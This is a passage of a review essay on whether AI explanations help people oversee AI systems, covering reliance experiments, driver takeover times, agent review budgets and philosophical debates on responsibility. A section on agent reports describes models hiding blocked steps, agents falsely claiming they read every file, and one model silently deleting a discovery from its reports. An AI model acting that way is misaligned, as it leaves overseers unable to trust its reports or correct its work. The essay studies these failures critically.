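Mishra and colleagues found that people do treat agreement this way. Some participants saw two extra assessments of each car, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. The researchers chose listings for which the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. Yet when the assessments agreed, showing them increased the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8%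 to 80.0% and reduced the share of mistakes they caught from 37.5% to 25.0%.

Showing people that the assessments disagreed barely helped them catch mistakes. They caught 46.2% without seeing the conflict and 46.7% when they could see it. They may not have known how to interpret the conflict, since each explanation supported its own assessment and none explained why the two differed. There were only eight wrong listings of each kind, so these percentages depend on a few cars. Mishra and colleagues also cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

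Both assessments in the used-car study came from the same language model, GPT-5.1, in separate sessions. They could easily share a mistake, even though they looked like two separate opinions on the screen.

### Thinking first and learning from results

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. One had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's. The designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less.

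The apartment experiments support this too. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before learning that there was a model. Those who then saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than similar groups in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the three bathrooms. This compares separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

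But deciding first does not make people read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. To test attention, the researchers included one explanation with a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. But in 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before making their final choice.

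The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the AI's own 73%, so they were not simply being careless. They seem to have focused on the cases where the AI disagreed with their first choice, since they took a little over half as long when it agreed. On the question with the hidden instruction, it had agreed with every participant. Focusing on disagreements is a sensible way to save time, but a person whose first impression matches the AI's mistake has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal it.

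People might use explanations better if they got feedback afterwards on whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse, by a standardised difference of 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

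This result is promising, but it does not show that feedback was the cause. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. The studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right, but the highlights still made them more likely to accept wrong advice about beer. Feedback may have helped with the book reviews, where the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise.

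Useful feedback is also hard to get in some jobs. A bank learns only months later whether a borrower repaid, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A safety driver who takes the wheel does not see where the car would have gone. If she doesn't take it and nothing goes wrong, she may never learn that the car was following a seam of tar.

### Short tasks and lay participants

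Most of these studies recruited members of the public through websites that pay people for short tasks. Professionals know more about their subject and might get more out of an explanation. The few studies of professionals have mixed results, and most do not test whether people catch mistakes.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for imaginary patients. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features mattered did not increase their influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so asking users' opinions is a poor way to test an explanation.

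*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the gain from the map was not significant. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study of deferral became less accurate when they saw the AI's bad estimates, despite their expertise.

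Some studies that report better performance don't test whether people catch mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only cases in which the advice was correct, so they could have earned a perfect score by agreeing every time. The researchers acknowledge this and say that wrong advice could have different effects.

The clearest benefit for professionals came from explanations seen before starting work. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes experiments with 149 German estate agents, who predicted apartment prices, and 200 finance and insurance workers, who predicted whether borrowers would repay. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI without seeing its answer. Some had first studied charts of how the AI generally used each piece of information. Those who had became better at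 judging their own ability, handed over more cases and chose those cases more effectively. These improvements occurred mainly when the AI's approach differed from their own, because the difference made them less overconfident.

Explanations can therefore help people decide which work to give an AI. That is a different skill from catching its mistakes, since these participants saw none of the AI's answers until the end. They were more like a driver deciding whether to switch on the automation before a difficult stretch of road than one deciding whether to take the wheel on the ramp.

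The tasks themselves are also unlike most supervision. Haag included only tasks with a right and a wrong choice, and measured only how often people chose correctly. Steering does not divide so neatly, and neither does choosing the dose of a drug. In Berger and colleagues' collection, the typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. A person can adopt a habit in that time, such as trusting the AI above a certain confidence, but cannot learn much about when a particular system fails. (The experiments also mostly let people take as long as they needed, or at least several minutes.)

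*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more realistic test, in which doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive-care unit. An experimenter playing the nurse asked them for a prescription, and some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. Such tests can expose professionals to dangerous advice without putting patients at risk, but they take far more work than an online survey.

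Even a realistic simulation usually has to include far more mistakes than a good system would make, so that researchers have enough to study. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 25% of the used cars, 40% of the hotel reviews and half of the claims in the fact-checking study. People who see a mistake every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. None of these experiments put people in the position of a safety driver, who may watch her car merge correctly hundreds of times before it reaches a ramp with a tar seam.

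## Can a supervisor use explanations in time and at scale?

Unlike the participants in most of those experiments, the safety driver on the ramp has only seconds to use an explanation, and a person supervising AI agents may have thousands to read in a day.

### How long it takes to take over a car

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how quickly people take back control from an automated car, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time ran from the moment a warning began or a hazard appeared until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown, and people generally took longer when they had longer. Other circumstances also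 made a difference:

| Circumstance | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Hands-free visual task, such as reading a fixed screen | +0.29 |
| Warning instead of no warning | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

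A driver who has touched the wheel may not have regained control. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 129-study analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well, and that averages hide the unusually slow drivers who are likely to crash. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links quicker takeovers to harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes, although emergencies may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier reviews that judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate.

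Suppose the car starts to drift at 100 kilometres an hour with 200 metres of ramp left, which it will cover in 7.2 seconds. If the driver notices at once and takes over after the average 2.7 seconds, she has 4.5 seconds to steer into the gap. If she first spends three seconds reading the car's stated reason and one second looking for the truck in her mirror, she has half a second. Adding these times may exaggerate the delay, because the 2.7 seconds already includes some time for deciding. Even so, she would be wiser to take the wheel first and read the reason later, when it can no longer affect her decision. A spoken reason would let her keep her eyes on the road, but ten words take at least as long to say as to read.

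Some systems are too far away for a supervisor to respond quickly. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2024) notes that radio is generally unusable under water, so autonomous underwater vehicles depend on cables with limited range or on slow sound signals. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in water, so an explanation from a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes about ten seconds to reach the operator, and her command takes another ten to get back.

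### Choosing when to explain

A supervisor has more time to use an explanation that comes before the action. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Na Du, Jacob Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 people in a driving simulator, where the car explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all. People trusted the car more and preferred it when the explanation came first, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. The experiment did not measure whether they caught the car's mistakes. To explain an action in advance, the car must also detect that the action needs explaining, and a network that mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking may treat the merge as routine.

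Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, designed a robot that chooses when to justify its advice. In their computer game, a person digs for treasure in a maze while drones search from above and recommend a route. The system offers a justification only if its value V exceeds its cost C, where

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

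D is the difference between the reward the system expects from its new route and the reward the person expects from her own. T measures how far the two routes differ, with more weight on the squares nearest to her. The designers set the weights, written as Greek letters, and the penalty for interrupting her.

Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recordings of the game and rated, from 1 to 5, how useful a justification would be at various moments. Justifying every turn scored 2.34 and justifying every fourth turn scored 2.74. Choosing the moments with the formula scored 4.16, with as many justifications as the four-turn schedule. This is good evidence that an explanation is more welcome when something surprising has happened, though it comes from a small group of specialists who were not playing.

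The system cannot directly observe what the person expects, so it assumes that she still expects the last route it recommended and offers a justification when its advice changes. If the advice was wrong from the start and doesn't change, the formula does not trigger an interruption.

In a second experiment, 91 people played the game. Some saw a sentence comparing the likely results of the old and new routes, some saw maps of where treasure was likely to be, and some saw no justification. People took 1.7 seconds to move after seeing a sentence and 2.9 seconds after seeing a map. They followed the advice on 56% of turns with a sentence and 45% of turns with a map. People who saw sentences also found the most treasure, an average of 8.9 items, compared with 7.4 for those who saw maps and 6.3 for those who saw neither.

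The drones usually gave good advice, so people benefited from following it. The sentences stated results without the evidence behind them, which may be why people read them quickly and complied. Under time pressure, people could find an explanation most convenient when it gives them least to check. If the adviser were bad, the same readiness to comply would be overreliance.

### Watching a system that is usually right

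The takeover studies also assume that the driver reacts to a warning or an obvious hazard. If neither occurs, she has to notice the drift herself, perhaps after months of uneventful driving. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. People were supposed to catch the faults that the automation missed. They caught about a third of them when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

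A safety driver has no second task, which should help her. But the automation in that experiment, like the AI in most studies of explanations, failed far more often than a good driving system would. As the system improves, she gets less practice at noticing failures and less reason to expect them.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this also applies to AI agents. Users develop approval fatigue, approving one request after another until they stop paying attention. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes the tests. They also lose track of the code itself, which makes even simple faults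 hard to find and fix.

An explanation can remind a supervisor what the system is doing, but she must already know some of this to judge the explanation. If a car's explanation mentions a truck, a driver who has been watching the traffic knows whether the truck is close enough to matter, but one who has just looked up has to work that out while reading.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make users think, interfaces that help them catch up, staff rotation, and regular practice of the skills they would need to take over. Their argument relies on other people's studies, some of which concern quite different tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They argue plausibly that using agents weakens oversight, but do not show by how much or whether the remedies work.

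### A review budget

An AI agent may take thousands of steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing code, on a task that would occupy a skilled person for a day. Suppose it takes 2,000 steps, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to read and judge the explanation for each. Reviewing the whole task would take almost 17 hours, about twice as long as doing the work by hand. For a company whose agents complete ten such tasks a day, the calculation is

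supervisors = (tasks per day × steps per task × seconds per step) / seconds each supervisor can review per day

If each supervisor can read carefully for six hours, or 21,600 seconds, this gives (10 × 2,000 × 30) / 21,600, or about 28 supervisors. A company with only one has to choose what she reads:

| What she reads | Time needed per day |
|---|---|
| Every step of the ten tasks | 167 hours |
| A random 3.6% of the steps | 6 hours |
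| 1% of the steps, chosen as the most consequential | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Ten final reports, at ten minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Shorter explanations would not solve the problem. If the supervisor reviewed all 20,000 steps in six hours, she would have about one second for each, enough to click "approve" but not to read a sentence. Albrecht and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and compare it to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A random sample would have a 3.6% chance of including any particular harmful step.

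Reading the most consequential 1% is more promising. Unlike a car on a ramp, a software agent can usually wait before it deletes a database or sends a payment, so its designers can give the supervisor time. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says human control requires the ability to make informed choices within adequate timeframes. But every pause reduces the speed that made the agent attractive, and 200 pauses a day could bring back approval fatigue. Somebody also has to decide in advance which steps are consequential. Deleting a database is an obvious choice, but an agent can do just as much damage by reading the wrong column of a spreadsheet at step 40 and building everything else on it.

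Software can read far more than a person can. For its own use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced monitoring of full trajectories, the complete records of an agent's actions and chains of thought. This monitoring can cover every step, but a monitor that is a language model can make the same errors as the agent and raise false alarms.

### When the report is all the supervisor reads

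A supervisor who cannot follow an agent's steps depends on the agent's account of them. She then oversees the final report rather than the steps, and she has little reason to look for problems it omits.

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

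For example, an accountant might ask an agent to check this year's payments against last year's contracts. If the contracts file is missing, the agent might compare the payments with one another and report that it found no irregularities. The report could be true, but the accountant would wrongly believe that the agent had checked the payments against the contracts.

If the supervisor sees only the report, fewer bad actions do not make up for worse reporting. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes and discloses eight, while a newer one makes six and discloses three. The newer agent leaves the supervisor unaware of three mistakes instead of two.

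OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The fix is easy and useful, and it suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when asked to. But the instructions help only where developers include them, and they address a kind of omission that OpenAI had already found.

Agents from other companies also leave things out. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' reports with records of the files they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open every file. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with these misleading reports as in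 runs where they opened every file.

These rates imply that, out of 100 reviews, about 33 would be complete, 13 would be incomplete with the gaps disclosed, and 53 would be incomplete with no gaps disclosed. If the reports of complete reviews also mentioned no gaps, a supervisor would receive 86 reports that appeared complete, and more than 60% of them would describe incomplete reviews. Letting an agent delegate to sub-agents increased the number of files it covered but did not fix the misleading reports.

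A supervisor can find this omission without any explanation, because a simple program can compare the list of files with the log of files opened. That check is much faster than reading the steps and does not depend on the agent's honesty. But it cannot show whether the agent understood a file it opened, and most statements in a report, such as "the design is secure", have no matching log entry.

Some omissions look more deliberate. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models an invented scenario in which they had made a dangerous scientific discovery and had to send a progress report that might leak to the military. GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the trials it deleted the discovery without reporting it. GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models rarely deleted the discovery, and always said so when they did. Keeping a weapon from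 the military might be a good reason to leave the discovery out, but the people in charge would not have known there was a decision to make.

An agent can also lose information before it writes the report. During long sessions, models have had to summarise their earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out why a fix failed, and lets GPT-6 Astra keep separate notes in Codex to preserve such details. Without good notes, an agent could honestly report everything it still has on record but omit an important failure.

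### Explaining one part of a system

Many autonomous systems have several components, and explaining one of them may not explain what the whole system did. Suppose the car has a vision network that finds lane markings, a set of rules that picks a manoeuvre, and a controller that turns the wheel. At the tar seam, an explanation of the controller would say that it steered right to stay in the centre of the lane, and an explanation of the rules would say that the car should keep to its lane until it can merge. Both explanations could be completely faithful without revealing that the vision network had put the lane in the wrong place.

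Winikoff (2024) argues in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that explainable AI research concentrates too much on single components. He imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The car answers that another vehicle was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the manoeuvre, and further questions lead to the image-processing component, which had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because packages hid part of the person's body. The system had therefore given priority to avoiding the nearby cars.

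To make such an inquiry possible, Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer, with a single interface that passes questions between them. An answer about the rules would include a link to the vision system's output, so the investigator could trace the mistake to its source. Questions such as "Why didn't you change lanes?" also require either a record of the alternatives the system considered or a way to run the component again. Recording everything could take a lot of storage, and the recorders would need protection against tampering.

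Winikoff presents this as a set of research problems, not a finished system. One is what to do when no single component is responsible, for example when several components follow a protocol that produces a bad result. AI agents have this problem too. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems in which separate models plan, act and evaluate, and one may fail to give another the information it needs. Each model's explanation might then be reasonable given the information that model had, and a supervisor would have to compare several explanations to find what was missing.

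### Using explanations before and after the event

Unlike the driver, Winikoff's investigator has time to ask follow-up questions. Defenders of explanations can therefore accept that explanations are of little use on the ramp and still value them for design, testing and accident investigation. For example, an engineer who has traced the car's drift to the tar seam can add pictures of seams to the training data.

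Her findings could also help the driver before the next trip. A briefing that the car tends to drift right at diagonal tar seams takes a minute to read in a car park and uses no time on the ramp. The driver could then practise in a simulator. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, people took control a full second faster the second time, although practice with one kind of failure may not help as much with another.

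This use of explanations fits a principle that Albrecht and colleagues quote from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. Other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. If nobody can correct the car within seven seconds, its designers have to test and correct it more thoroughly beforehand.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that we can rely this heavily on testing for AI agents, because an agent can combine its tools in more sequences than anyone can list, and testing long tasks is expensive. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while the agents work. An investigation starts only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. A car crash is hard to miss, but a company may never learn that its agent skipped a file, so an engineer needs to examine some tasks that appear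 to have gone well.

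## Does responsible human control require explanations?

Engineers can use explanations to find faults after something has gone wrong. Some philosophers argue that explanations have a more basic role in supervision, because a person who makes a decision with an AI's help often cannot be responsible for it unless she knows the AI's reasons. Critics reply that people responsibly rely on many things they cannot explain, including medicines, animals and one another.

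### From responsibility to reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument in detail. By a responsible person they mean someone whom others can fittingly praise or blame. Their premises are roughly these:

1. When an AI-supported decision with high stakes wrongs somebody, there should be a person who is responsible for it.
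2. Often there will be such a person only if a human makes the final decision.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, including what makes it wrong.
4. If she disagrees with the AI and her own reasons are not conclusive, she is in that position only if she knows the AI's reasons.

In their main example, a manager called Herbert hires staff using a system that ranks applicants. It gives April, a Black woman, a low rank because of her race and gender. If the system had rejected her automatically, she would have suffered discrimination, but there might have been nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

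Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. First, someone who can expect blame has an incentive to decide carefully. Second, it seems unjust if nobody owes April an apology, because people built and used the system that harmed her, whereas nobody wronged Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. The incentive does not really require a blameworthy person, since a company that had to pay for every discriminatory rejection would also take care. Money is a poorer substitute for an apology, although Baum and colleagues allow that compensation may sometimes be enough.

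Herbert is a clearer candidate for responsibility than developers or senior managers, because he sees April's application and makes the decision. Many people contribute to an AI system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen a particular bad output. Even the least biased system anyone could build might treat a few applicants unfairly, in which case its developers did nothing wrong.

The safety driver on the ramp is probably an exception. Baum and colleagues accept that there may be too little time to hand over control of a car, let alone to explain the situation. They say it may be right to leave the responsibility gap open if driverless cars prove clearly better than human drivers. They do not extend this to autonomous weapons, where they think the stakes are too high.

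The premise about knowledge reflects the common view that people are not to blame for what they could not have known they were doing. Suppose someone turns on a light and, through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting him. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy body has accredited the system and he cannot see its reasons, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change that even if the system never used her race directly. If the explanation cited her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and begin to doubt the ranking.

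Knowing that such systems are sometimes biased may not make Herbert responsible, because using an accredited system may be a reasonable risk. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is responsible for the crash, even though she did not know a car was coming, because she knowingly took an unreasonable risk. The case for responsibility is stronger for a manager who uses a system that nobody has tested.

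Statistics might also reveal the bias without any explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses Krishnan's argument that the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to identify discrimination. Baum and colleagues reply that overall figures can hide it. For example, a system could accept every Black man and every white woman and reject everyone else. If the four groups were the same size, it would accept half the men, half the women, half the Black applicants and half the white applicants, but no Black women. Breaking the figures down by race and gender together would expose this, provided the company had recorded both.

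The explanation also has to be faithful, which is a more serious difficulty for the argument. If the system used April's race but the explanation cited her lack of experience, Herbert would be more confident that he was not discriminating when in fact he was. Baum and colleagues require explanations to cite information that contributed to the recommendation. But one method they suggest for producing explanations is to imitate the original system with a simpler model, as LIME does, and the simpler model may rely on different features.

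### When Herbert and the system disagree

Suppose Herbert reads the ten leading applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale and relevant experience, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would make those strengths a reason not to hire her. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary.

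If Herbert knew the system's reasons, he could look for the source of the disagreement. He and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, which he can check in her CV. Or they may agree about the facts but weigh them differently. In one version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, sees a rich and well-connected family that could be useful to the company.

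Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. He would not learn whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled out her degree. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to include the most relevant reasons, their strengths and how they affect one another.

Herbert could rely on past results instead. Suppose he is right about 70% of applicants, the system is right about 85%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, they would disagree on 360, and the system would be right on 255 of those. Following the system would then be reasonable rather than arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede that a difference in track record eases the problem, but note that the two records may be equally good or hard to establish. A company rarely learns how well the applicants it rejected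 would have done.

A reliable track record answers only part of the argument. It gives Herbert a good reason to follow the system, but he cannot tell from it whether this rejection is one of the discriminatory ones. If it is, his decision could still be reasonable, which would leave April with nobody to blame.

Baum and colleagues also say that the system is pointless when it agrees with Herbert, because he would have made the same decision without it. But by the figures above, the two would agree on 640 decisions and be right on 595 of them, so agreement would raise Herbert's chance of being right from 70% to 93%. The real gain would be smaller if they tended to make the same mistakes. If Herbert and the system shared a prejudice against April, they would both reject her, and no disagreement would prompt him to ask for reasons.

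The argument is therefore most convincing when a person has time to think, disagrees with the system, lacks decisive evidence of her own and can get a faithful explanation.

### If people can check the reasons, do they need the system?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether an AI made it. Robbins adds that when an explanation is needed, a person can judge it only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if people know that, programmers can write those considerations into ordinary software, and machine learning is unnecessary.

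However, recognising a bad reason takes much less knowledge than writing a complete procedure. Herbert knows a postcode is a poor reason to reject someone, even though he could not write a formula for choosing managers. Similarly, the engineer knows a line of tar is not a lane marking, but she could not write rules that reliably find lane markings among thousands of pixels. An explanation can also give people reasons they had not thought of. If the system reports that people like April tend to leave within a year, Herbert can check this against the company's records.

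Robbins's argument holds for some decisions. If people can list the acceptable considerations and say how to combine them, a short set of readable rules of the kind Rudin recommends is better than a black box. The argument also holds if a system detects a pattern in a scan that no doctor has connected with the disease. An explanation that highlights the pattern gives the doctor nothing to check, so she can only ask how often the system is right.

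### Medicines whose workings nobody knows

In medicine, that may be the right question. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because patients do better on it, although how it works is still uncertain. In a 2019 paper, Alex John London argues that medical AI should meet the same standard. He writes, in a passage Buijsman quotes, that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones "can result in harms to patients whose diseases go undiagnosed".

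Buijsman replies that an AI's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but a test of an AI usually measures the AI alone, even though a doctor will decide how to act on its advice. Better advice can lead to worse decisions. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse and put in less effort than those whose AI was right 75% of the time.

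The study shows that accuracy is not enough, but it does not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods do little to improve people's decisions, which fits the other experiments on reliance. Buijsman suggests that the methods fail because they do not make people understand the system. London's comparison with medicines suggests another solution, testing the doctor and the AI together in a trial. Buijsman accepts that if their patients do better, no objection based on outcomes remains.

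One could still object on behalf of the people the decisions affect. Unlike a patient offered lithium, April cannot refuse the ranking. Some philosophers Buijsman discusses, including Vredenburgh, argue that people need explanations to make their own case and pursue their goals. On this view, a system that leaves people without explanations could wrong them even if its results were excellent.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque AI apart from the final decision. One health insurer's system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee can therefore explain every rejection without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined each image independently, and a woman went for further tests if either of them flagged it. A system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and tests to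 the doctor without indicating whether the patient has the disease.

These designs avoid many of the problems of disagreement, because nobody has to choose between an AI's verdict and their own. They are less suitable for hiring, because an applicant whom a system puts through automatically takes a place that April might have had, whereas paying one insurance claim does not usually take money from another claimant. The company would therefore have to explain its acceptances as well as its rejections.

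### Soldiers, dogs and predictable machines

Soldiers have long worked with partners that cannot explain themselves. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares opaque military AI to a combat assault dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but after long training together she can predict what it will do and knows when not to release it. An animal psychologist might be much better than the handler at explaining dogs in general, but worse at predicting what this dog will do.

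Wood also describes a pet dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means he is looking for somewhere to relieve himself, and another means he has found food and hopes to reach it before his owner notices. Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when he has found food, but that explanation does not help a stranger who does not know how fast he normally sniffs.

Wood argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair a system. Soldiers need to know when it will work and when it will fail, which they learn by training with it. An explanation might even make matters worse if commanders treat it as an ethical "check box" and hand the system to people who barely know it. As an example of what can go wrong, Wood cites Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all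 290 people on board. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, its poor interface and failures of communication, rather than opacity.

The comparison with dogs is weakest where a machine's failures are unlike an animal's. A handler can often see that a dog is tired, frightened or distracted. The steering network shows no such signs at a tar seam, and the driver will not learn to expect trouble there from a thousand ordinary merges. Wood leaves out systems that keep learning in the field, but a software update can also make a handler's experience out of date overnight.

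Baum and colleagues could add that someone can predict a system's behaviour without knowing whether a particular action is right. A soldier may know that a targeting system is nearly always correct but not whether the vehicle on her screen is an ambulance. She is responsible for releasing the system where she knows it mistakes ambulances for targets, but if it hits an ambulance where it has always worked, her skill at predicting it does not make her responsible for that mistake. Familiarity with a system can support responsibility for deploying it, but responsibility for each of its decisions requires knowledge of the individual case. An explanation can provide that knowledge, though a clear view of the vehicle is often a better source.

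### Human decisions are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding a full account of an AI's workings is a double standard, because we accept a judge's sentence without examining the judge's brain. They also say that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

The "choice blindness" experiments of Johansson and colleagues are often cited as evidence. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. If human reasons are like this, it seems unfair to dismiss an AI's after-the-fact explanations for being unfaithful.

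Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason affects what people do next. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. This gives her an incentive to make experience count from then on, so her statement may become true even if it was false when she made it.

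Follow-up experiments provide some support. When people in the choice-blindness studies chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended rather than the one they had first chosen. In another study, people were misled about which side of a political question they had taken. Many accepted the false report, and their changed attitudes could last a week, especially if they had given reasons for them.

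An AI's explanation usually has no such effect. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate explanation program attributes the predictions to age. Age and ethnicity are correlated, so the explanation will often seem to fit. But it will remain false until a programmer notices, because the explanation program does not change the system that makes the predictions.

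This is a good answer to the claim that human and machine decisions are equally opaque, but it protects April less than it may seem to. If Herbert rejects her out of prejudice and cites her lack of experience, he can cite somebody else's grades the next day. Because people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, Peters infers that they usually keep to their stated reasons. But colleagues can make that accusation only if they see enough of Herbert's decisions to compare them. The choice-blindness follow-ups also show that people become attached to a choice they never made, which makes them more predictable but not fairer.

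Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, mainly where other people check them, and does not deny that AI may be better overall. The difference between people and machines may also not be permanent. A language model can read a reason it wrote earlier in a conversation, and this may influence its later answers, although it does not face colleagues who will remember that reason a month later.

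### Is opacity a superficial problem?

In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) call the black-box problem superficial. They divide it into four problems and dismiss two of them, opacity and justification.

They argue that opacity is not a real problem, because people understand learning algorithms better than they understand minds. Engineers know how an algorithm searches for patterns, while psychologists are still trying to find out how a mind reaches a decision. They take much the same view of justification as *Reasonable Machines*, namely that it is enough to find a good argument for a decision afterwards, and that a logical module could search for one.

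They consider strangeness and unpredictability the two real problems. People understand one another by assuming that others have beliefs and desires, which is hard to do with a "soulless" algorithm. People also dislike surprises, although the point of using machine learning is to find patterns that nobody expected.

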